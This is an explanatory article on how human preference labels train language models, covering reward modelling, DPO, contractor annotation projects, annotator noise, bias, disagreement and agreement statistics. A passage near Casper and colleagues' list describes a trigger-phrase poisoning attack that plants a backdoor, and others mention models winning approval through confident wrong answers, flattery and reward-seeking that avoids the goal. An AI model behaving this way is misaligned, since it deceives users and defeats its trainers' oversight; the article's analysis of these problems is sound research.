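# Annotator misbehaviour, bias and disagreement in human preference data for language model training

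## How human choices become a training signal

Human preference data records the choices people make between answers from a language model. Someone reads a question and two answers, then marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to adjust the model so that it writes more answers of the kind people picked. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used it on their chatbots.

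The annotators who make these choices include crowd workers, contractors, specialists, and ordinary users who click a button in the product. They can be careless or dishonest, and they can favour long or flattering answers without noticing. Careful annotators can also disagree. All of these labels go into training together and affect the trained model.

A language model first learns to predict the next word on web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. No formula measures helpfulness, so developers ask people to choose between answers. People can recognise a good answer much more easily than they can write one.

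The method took its present form in work on simulated robots and Atari games rather than language, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better behaviour, taking three to five seconds per pair. Nobody could watch everything the system did, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions to score the rest. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

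### From a choice to a score

With a language model, the process begins with a prompt, the text a user types in. Suppose the user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model writes two answers. Answer A gives a limit of three or four days and includes advice to cool the rice quickly. Answer B gives a limit of a week. An annotator picks A. The two answers and this choice, called the label, make a preference pair.

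A reward model learns from many such pairs. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which puts out a single number, a score, for any answer. Call the two scores r_A and r_B. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the gap between them into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

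The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 1/1.37, which is 0.73. It therefore predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the gap. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

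Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as the formula allows. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If the reward model already scores A three points higher than B, the penalty is 0.05 for a label of A and 3.05 for a label of B. The penalty for a label of B is the same whether it came from a slip of the mouse or from an expert who spotted a hidden error in A, and in both cases the training step raises B's score relative to A's.

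Many rating screens let annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early screen, for example, had an eight-point scale. But Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that Anthropic and others reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which accompanies an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, describes how to keep the strength of a preference by multiplying the penalty by it. The reasoning is that annotators make more mistakes when their preference is slight, so a slight preference should move the scores less.

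The scores then train the policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The objective also penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting model. Without this penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of answers that no annotator compared, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

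Ouyang and colleagues used this process to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Annotators preferred answers from the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger at 175 billion. The researchers wrote that they had fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

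*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model.

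### How the work is done in 2026

Developers commonly buy labels from companies that recruit and manage annotators. In Lambert's account, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones, while both sides work out what they want.

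*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September and based on leaked OpenAI documents, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and summarises what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. Under the guidelines, answers should be helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and contractors should watch for flattery and for answers in which ChatGPT poses as a human. The dashboard hides the username but sometimes shows a summary of what the user has asked about before and where they may live.

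The summarising stage matters because the annotator must guess a stranger's intentions. Ouyang and colleagues had the same worry about InstructGPT, because their contractors saw only the prompt and could misread what its writer wanted.

Project Lily pays reviewers more than $50 an hour, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under ‘Project Lily’* (Patel, 2026), which draws on the 404 Media reporting. One reviewer complained there that the rules keep changing and often conflict. Reviewers also do not grade accuracy, beyond flagging obvious mistakes. A high rating from this project therefore means roughly that an answer suited the guidelines in force at the time, and it is weak evidence that the answer was true.

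Other projects are much larger. Some of OpenAI's have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that hires contractors and supplies them to AI developers. On projects this large, some contractors only review others' work, partly to catch those who use a chatbot to do the task. Anthropic has confirmed that it also uses human reviewers, for users who switch the setting on, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

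Product users also supply labels, mostly without thinking of it as work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and their choices between side-by-side answers. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI also used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in training. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down click is weaker evidence than a contractor's comparison, because the user has no guidelines, usually has no second answer to compare with, and may be reacting to the answer's tone, its speed or the bad news it contains.

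Many preference labels now come from other language models instead of people. In mathematics or programming, a developer can often create preference data automatically by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the proportions of human and AI labels used to train the latest models.

Most human preference data is proprietary, and vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing it. As of 2026, by Lambert's count, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. The largest recent human-annotated datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Researchers who want to measure error, bias or disagreement therefore work mostly with a few open datasets or pay for small experiments of their own, and their findings may not apply to a workforce of ten thousand with private guidelines.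 Leaks such as the Project Lily documents describe working conditions but do not provide error rates.

### What a label takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry formula treats every label as evidence about one hidden set of scores. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write out the usual setup as a single human whose desires fit some reward function, plus random noise, and warn that it fails to match reality in several ways. For a label to mean what the formula takes it to mean, three things have to hold:

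- The annotator has a preference between the two answers.
- The annotator reports that preference truthfully.
- Other people share it, above all the people who will use the model.

Carelessness breaks the assumption that annotators have a preference to report. If an annotator clicks without reading, the label carries no information about either answer. Errors like this, which do not depend on what the answers contain, are random label noise. In the earlier pair with a score gap of 1, attentive annotators choose A 73% of the time. If one label in ten is a random click, A's share falls only to 71%. Christiano and colleagues built this allowance into their version of the formula, because people slip at a fairly constant rate however obvious the choice is. Without it, the formula predicts that annotators will choose the lower-scoring answer less than 1% of the time at a gap of 5, but with one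 random click in ten the true figure cannot drop below 5%.

A preference can also be missing when nobody is at fault. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two answers with very similar content. Whichever button a user presses there, the label will look like any other. Lambert's lecture slides, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, also question whether all of a person's wants can be put on one scale. That idea rests on a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which holds only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Lambert argues that annotators satisfy essentially none of the axioms, since their preferences shift during the work and depend on how the screen frames the choice.

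*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the weaker claim that the formula is a local approximation, not that human values really are a single number. The InstructGPT results fit this interpretation better. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on annotators whose labels had been used in training, the models predicted about 72% of the choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. A single score per answer evidently captures part of what people prefer but leaves out a good deal.

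Deliberately false labels break the assumption that annotators report truthfully. An annotator who gives an adversarial label has read both answers, knows that A is better, and marks B. An adversarial label does more damage than a random click, because a random click is right half the time. If a tenth of the labels on the rice question are reversed on purpose, A's share falls to 68%, twice the drop that carelessness caused. If half are reversed, the two answers look equal. An annotator who lies selectively, for instance on only one subject, can do harm in that subject while hardly affecting the overall figures.

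Systematic bias usually breaks the assumption that other people share the preference. The annotators read the answers and report their preferences honestly, but their judgement leans the same way across many items. Suppose answer B is longer, and hurried annotators give it two extra points for length alone. A's 1-point lead becomes a 1-point lead for B, and annotators now choose the worse answer 73% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same people only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model. A user who acts on the answer and eats the rice would want A. If users share the annotators' bias towards length, however, all three assumptions hold and the label still misleads, because it records approval and people can approve of a bad answer.

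Disagreement among annotators breaks the same assumption. For example, a prompt might ask for comments on a poem, with one blunt answer and one gentle answer. Half the annotators prefer the blunt answer by three points and half prefer the gentle one by three points, and all of them read carefully and answer honestly. Researchers call such a pair a diverging preference. The blunt answer gets 95% of the choices in one half and 5% in the other, or 50% overall. The reward model therefore fits a gap of zero between the answers, as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

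## What the 2023 survey by Fernandes and colleagues gathered

In *Bridging the Gap*, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) brought together many of these problems. They reviewed how researchers use human feedback to improve systems that write text, including translators, summarisers and chatbots. They ran no experiments, so each claim about annotators is only as strong as the study they cite for it. Most of the survey concerns training methods. The problems with annotators take up little more than a page in section 6.2, which covers variance in judgement, bias in judgement and ethics.

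Fernandes and colleagues describe feedback as a function that takes a prompt and one or more answers and returns a judgement, such as a score, a ranking or a written comment. They call this a simplification, because different people can give contradictory feedback on the same answers. They also note that most of the problems in section 6.2 of the survey occur in other annotation work too. Most of their evidence comes from that work, as there was little else to cite in 2023. Only two of the six feedback datasets they list concern language assistants. One has labels from hired crowd workers, and the other was scraped from Reddit.

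### Variance in judgement

Fernandes and colleagues write that annotators may label the same item differently because the task or criteria are unclear, the question is a matter of taste, or the item has more than one reasonable interpretation. Clearer guidelines help with an unclear task but can't settle a matter of taste. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure how much annotators agree, but a low value doesn't show why they disagree. The survey gives no agreement figures for preference pairs.

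Fernandes and colleagues suggest treating people as "noisily-rational", meaning that they usually choose what they value more but sometimes make mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula already does this. They also suggest estimating how reliable each annotator is, writing clear guidelines, and asking for reasons along with rankings. Reliability estimates make sense if there is a right answer that some annotators miss more often than others. They would do harm in the earlier example of the blunt and gentle comments on a poem, where half of the careful annotators could be rated unreliable for having different taste.

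Fernandes and colleagues warn that reducing an answer's quality to a single number can be a hard and ill-defined task, which also adds to the variance. Rankings tend to be easier to collect.

### Instructions that steer annotators

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, because all the annotators may make the same mistake. If the instructions are vague or leading, for example, even annotators with no bias of their own may judge a slightly different question from the one the researchers had in mind.

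In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 collections of test questions for language models. Crowd workers had written the questions after reading instructions that contained an average of 8.4 samples. For each collection, the researchers identified the most common wording among the samples and then searched the finished collection for it. On average, this wording appeared in 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the workers' questions. In one collection, QUOREF, about 36% of the samples began with "What is the name", compared with about 59% of the workers' questions.

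A match like this could have an innocent explanation, since questions about the length of an event often begin with "How long". Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples in the instructions. In the event-length task, "How long" questions made up 38% without samples and 68% with them. In the QUOREF task, "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The group was small, but the effect was large in both tasks and fits the pattern across the 14 collections.

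The copied wording also affected the models. The researchers trained models on seven of the collections, using only questions with the dominant wording. The smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with that wording and 42.2 on the rest. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap, with averages of 56.4 and 52.4. Larger models had smaller gaps.

In mid-2023, the instruction bias in the survey was well supported for writing questions, but it was still a guess for preference labels. The workers in this study never chose between two answers, and an annotator who compares answers has no wording to copy. Sample comparisons in the guidelines could plausibly still teach annotators to reward the wrong feature, for instance if most of the winning samples happened to be bulleted lists, but *Don't Blame the Annotator* did not test this. Casper and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that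 there was no public research on how the framing of instructions affects RLHF.

### Anchoring and confirmation

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one sees. Fernandes and colleagues write that annotators who see a text on its own may fail to think of better alternatives and so rate it too highly. They cite *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) for this claim, but the experiments in that paper did not test it.

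Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations from an AI system help people make better decisions with it. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's suggested answer and its confidence. Some of those who saw the AI's answer also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that supported it. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly would bring little advantage.

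On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's suggestion and confidence got 89%. Adding an explanation of the suggested answer gave 88%, which was not a significant change, but this average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. But on the book reviews, explaining the AI's suggestion improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers think its mistakes there may have been easy enough to spot that people learned to distrust it.

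Bansal and colleagues mention anchoring only when they discuss these results. The workers saw the AI's suggestion before they had formed a view, which the paper warns makes independent judgement nearly impossible. The experiments did not compare this with showing the suggestion afterwards. Nobody in the experiments rated the quality of a text, alone or beside an alternative. The result closest to the survey's claim comes from a pilot with 50 workers per condition. Workers who saw highlights for both the positive and the negative reading of a review were less inclined to follow bad advice than workers who saw highlights only for the AI's choice. In the main experiments, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of highlighting.

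If people do overrate texts they see in isolation, the effect should be strongest in single ratings, such as a thumbs-up click. Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking annotators to rank several diverse answers. A preference pair partly does this, but it gives the annotator only one alternative. If both answers contain the same mistake, comparing them won't help the annotator notice it. The findings on explanations apply more directly to annotators who see an AI-written critique or a suggested rating next to the answers.

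The survey also connects anchoring to writing. People who write with a model's help may write differently from usual, which could change the corrections they suggest. The evidence is stronger here. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how their text might continue. Hidden prompts made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

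Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Accepting text to finish sooner does not fully explain these results. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. The effect was larger among those who wrote quickly but remained among those who spent four to six minutes.

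In a survey after the task, 45% of the group with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Both assistants moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. Few people noticed the slant. Among participants who probably already agreed with the model, only 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. People who agreed with the model also accepted more of its suggestions. This is the closest the cited experiments come to showing confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever fits one's existing opinion.

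The comparison group had no assistant, so the experiment can't separate every effect of using one. But the two assistants pushed people in opposite directions, which is hard to explain except by the assistants' opinions. The result is relevant to annotators who write or edit model answers with a model's help. It is less relevant to annotators who choose between finished answers, because they don't write the answers. Someone who reads one model's answers for weeks might come to share its opinions and then favour answers that express them, but Jakesch and colleagues measured opinion only once, in a session of about six minutes.

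### Positivity

People who train a learning system by rewarding it tend to give far more praise than criticism. Fernandes and colleagues draw this finding from studies of people teaching robots and other learning systems, published between 2008 and 2014 by Thomaz and Breazeal, Knox and Stone, and Amershi and colleagues. They warn that too much praise can lead a system to avoid its goal.

For example, suppose a person gives a robot one point for every sensible-looking move and five points for reaching a door, which ends the session. A robot that makes three moves and then reaches the door on its fourth earns eight points, while one that wanders for twenty moves earns twenty. If the robot learns to collect as many points as possible, it will avoid the door.

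Preference pairs largely remove the problem of positivity bias. A generous annotator might give two answers nine and eight points where a stricter one would give six and five, but both would choose the same answer. The policy also usually receives one score for a complete answer, so it has no stream of small rewards to prolong. Of the three biases that the survey illustrates with studies, positivity is therefore the least likely to be a problem for preference pairs. Generosity does more harm in thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because a user who clicks thumbs-up on both a good answer and a mediocre one hasn't shown which was better.

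### Ethical considerations

Fernandes and colleagues treat some disagreement as an ethical matter because people from different cultural or political groups may disagree about what counts as toxic, and because training on feedback moved models towards US liberal views in several studies. The rest of their discussion covers how annotation work affects annotators.

Fernandes and colleagues cite a survey of content moderators by Steiger and colleagues, which found harms ranging from slight discomfort to lasting psychological damage. They add that moderators probably see worse material, and more of it, than most people who annotate for model training. They also cite Shmueli and colleagues, who argue that labelling toxic text can exceed the "minimal risk" that exempts a US study from ethical review. They refer to a *TIME* article about annotators who earned $2 an hour or less for reviewing toxic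 content.

The survey discusses low pay as a form of exploitation but doesn't examine whether it makes the labels worse. Casper and colleagues do connect pay with quality, pointing out that annotators often earn a fixed amount per item and so have a reason to cut corners.

### The list in Casper and colleagues

Casper and colleagues cover much of the same material, but they separate problems that Fernandes and colleagues treat as one, and they judge how far RLHF can overcome each. They call a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if developers could overcome it only by using something other than RLHF.

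| Problem with human feedback | Judgement | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative annotators | Tractable | Developers may select people who agree with their own researchers |
| Harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | A model may learn to pander to them |
| Malicious annotators | Tractable | One person can slip false labels into the data |
| Careless mistakes | Tractable | Annotators have limited time and attention |
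| Missing information | Tractable | People judging a robot hand from flat images couldn't tell whether it was reaching for an object or just moving in front of it |
| Unsuitable conversations | Tractable | The examples may not resemble what users will ask |
| Tasks too hard to judge | Fundamental | Evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries |
| Misleading answers | Fundamental | A model can win approval by sounding confident when it is wrong |
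| Cost against quality | Fundamental | A fixed budget forces a choice between careful labels and long conversations |

These judgements are the authors' own and are based more on argument than measurement. The authors describe the boundary as soft, and count careless mistakes as tractable even though nobody can eliminate them. The distinction is still useful because a developer can pay for more time or check a careless annotator's work, but neither remedy is enough if the annotator cannot recognise the error after a thorough search.

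The entry for careless mistakes is too broad, however. It groups lapses of attention with cognitive biases and false memories, even though, according to the same paper, mistakes can be correlated across annotators. For example, when annotators are looking for harmless answers, many may come to prefer evasive ones. Collecting more labels won't correct a shared preference like that. Fernandes and colleagues are clearer because they discuss variance and bias separately.

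The survey barely covers deliberate bad labelling. One sentence mentions that feedback may be adversarial, and a footnote defines this as feedback that intentionally inverts a user's preferences or aims to mislead a model systematically. The survey doesn't estimate how often this happens or how much damage it does. Casper and colleagues describe an attack in which an annotator prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, so the model learns to misbehave when it sees that phrase. They cite successful similar attacks on models trained from written examples, some of which needed very few poisoned items. They called the problem tractable, although its size was not yet known and they said it was unclear how feasible the attack would be against RLHF.

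## Measuring whether annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Several teams have published agreement figures for preference data, mostly based on pairs that two or more annotators labelled. A few have also shown annotators the same item twice to measure whether they agree with themselves.

### How the statistics work

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It includes agreement by chance, which is common when there are only two options, since two annotators who chose by coin toss would agree half the time.

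Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept the same overall mix of labels but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For example, suppose two annotators label 100 pairs:

| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B | Total |
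|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator chose B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so P_o is 0.70. Each chooses A 60% of the time, so by chance both would choose A on 36% of the pairs and B on 16%, which makes P_e 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.18/0.48, or 0.375. When A and B are equally common, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one.

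Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales, with steps such as "slightly better" and "much better", and counts small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights on a five-step scale, a disagreement between opposite ends counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step.

Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example above it is 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works when each annotator labels only some of the items, as on any large project. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.21 for crowd workers who decided whether each of 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based response. The researchers had picked questions on which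 two models disagreed, so these were probably harder than average.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement can produce odd results when nearly all the labels are the same. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use what they remember about a user, reports a check in which two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgements but had a kappa of −0.010. Both had given the same label almost every time, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%. Their agreement on the common label was no evidence that they could agree on the rare exceptions. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem if the order of the answers is random, because A and B then win about equally often.

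### Agreement in published datasets

Casper and colleagues gave a range of 63% to 77% for agreement in three early RLHF projects: OpenAI's work on summarising, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020); InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues; and an early Anthropic assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

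| Project | Whose labels | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Annotators and researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| OpenAI summaries | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Annotators who supplied training labels | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | A separate group who supplied none | 77.3% |
| Anthropic assistant | Crowd workers and researchers | about 63% |

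Anthropic's researchers called their agreement figure poor. They had chosen crowd workers mainly for the quality of their writing and conversation, and checked agreement only afterwards. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's main group partly for agreement with its researchers. But screening doesn't obviously explain the gap, because the separate group did not take the screening test and agreed with each other more often than the main group did.

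Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to compare. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and a person's. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that many of the disagreements arose because one person had missed a detail, although people may also give way to each other in a discussion.

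Later datasets show no clear improvement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa was higher on law and regulation (0.503) than on the arts (0.348), where taste presumably matters more. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement among its human annotators.

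*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, both open datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the scores as a preference. Because the tasks were different, the higher figure doesn't show that HelpSteer2's annotators were more careful. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to taste and unclear prompts rather than mistakes.

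Some newer projects report much higher agreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.701 for a small group of PhD students who had an explicit written criterion for each comparison. The team removed the 15% of samples on which the annotators could not reach a consensus. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 for pairs of videos, after annotators practised in rounds until their agreement stopped changing. The team also planted test pairs and discarded all data from annotators who failed them.

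Removing difficult items can raise these statistics substantially. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students labelling each pair. Weighted kappa was 0.43, and it rose to 0.72 when the researchers dropped the 13% of pairs with the sharpest disagreement. The remaining labels had not changed, so an agreement figure means little unless researchers also report how much data they removed.

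### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every pair has a better answer and two annotators each pick it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 63% implies that p, the probability that an annotator is right, is about 0.76, and agreement of 77% implies about 0.87. Two annotators can therefore disagree on more than a third of pairs even if each is right on about three-quarters of all pairs.

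*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* reports 71.4% agreement between annotators. By the formula, this implies a p of about 0.83, so a model that always chose the better answer would match 83% of the individual labels and the majority of three annotators about 92% of the time. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels, and says that its own model, at 65.68%, closes most of the gap. That limit is too low unless, on every pair of answers, annotators either all agree or split evenly. Only then does agreement between two people equal the upper limit for matching one person's label.

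The formula also depends on assumptions that may be false. Anthropic's 63% is the rate of agreement between researchers and crowd workers, who may differ in skill. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowd workers would have to be right only 66% of the time to produce the same agreement. The formula also can't distinguish good judgement from shared bias, because swapping p and 1 − p gives the same result. In the earlier rice question example, hurried annotators chose the longer but worse answer 73% of the time. Two of them would agree on about 61% of such pairs, as often as two annotators who chose the better answer 73% of the time.

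Very different problems can also produce the same agreement figure, as in these three imaginary datasets:

| What is going on | Two people agree | One person makes the same choice again |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness: annotators click at random 29% of the time and otherwise pick the better answer | 75% | 75% |
| Ambiguity: half the pairs are clear, and half are so close that people choose at random | 75% | 75% |
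| Conflicting values: half the pairs are clear, and half divide people evenly by fixed tastes | 75% | 100% |

Disagreements caused by carelessness, ambiguity and conflicting values call for different responses. A developer could check careless annotators more closely or let people mark close pairs as ties, but neither would help with conflicting values. Showing annotators the same pairs again would identify conflicting values, because people with fixed tastes give the same answer again. Separating carelessness from ambiguity takes many labels per pair, to see whether the disagreements are concentrated on the same pairs.

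### Showing annotators the same item again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of self-consistency. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote both answers but used remembered details about the participant in only one. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 comparisons where they had first called the answer much better, and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits NVIDIA's reason for giving slight preferences less weight.

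This 68% is lower than most of the early figures for agreement between different people, although the tasks differed and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, some of the disagreement between annotators would probably appear even if one person did the work twice.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found something similar when they changed the format. Their students chose between the two answers in a pair and, at a different time, rated each answer separately. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice 60% of the time, while two different students made the same direct choice 59% of the time. Both figures count ties as a third option. The difference was clearer in weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and was 0.50 for the same student and 0.40 for different students.

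The pairs that caused sharp disagreement also changed with the format, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are inherently ambiguous and that difficulty depends more on task design. The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. With two labels per pair, one person's slip could cause a sharp disagreement, so the overlap would be incomplete even if the format had no effect.

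### Answers from people without a settled opinion

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that many labels do not record a preference. They start from research on opinion surveys, where the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

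In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which are views that people form while answering, from whatever comes to mind. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are identical. A constructed preference carries some information about a person's values, but it may change with the wording or the day.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people usually have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are more worried about judgements of harm, politics and values. They tested this on two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more.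 They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both percentages include differences that an attentive annotator should produce. The PRISM search matched prompts, not answers, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. The other 71 had different answers, and giving different answers different scores is part of an annotator's job. An appendix gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9% for a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

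The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs, so the three they considered equivalent are a better test. In those three, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But annotators rated the first wording 15 points higher on average, so some may have seen a real difference between the requests.

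The clearest cases come from PRISM. In 44 of them, the same annotator had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The gap averaged 35 points. The researchers sorted these cases into four kinds:

| Kind | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
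| Measurement artefact, such as a misunderstanding of the task | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

These examples show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so they acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. Three of the cases could also come from the "Hello" reply alone, since its three scores form three pairs.

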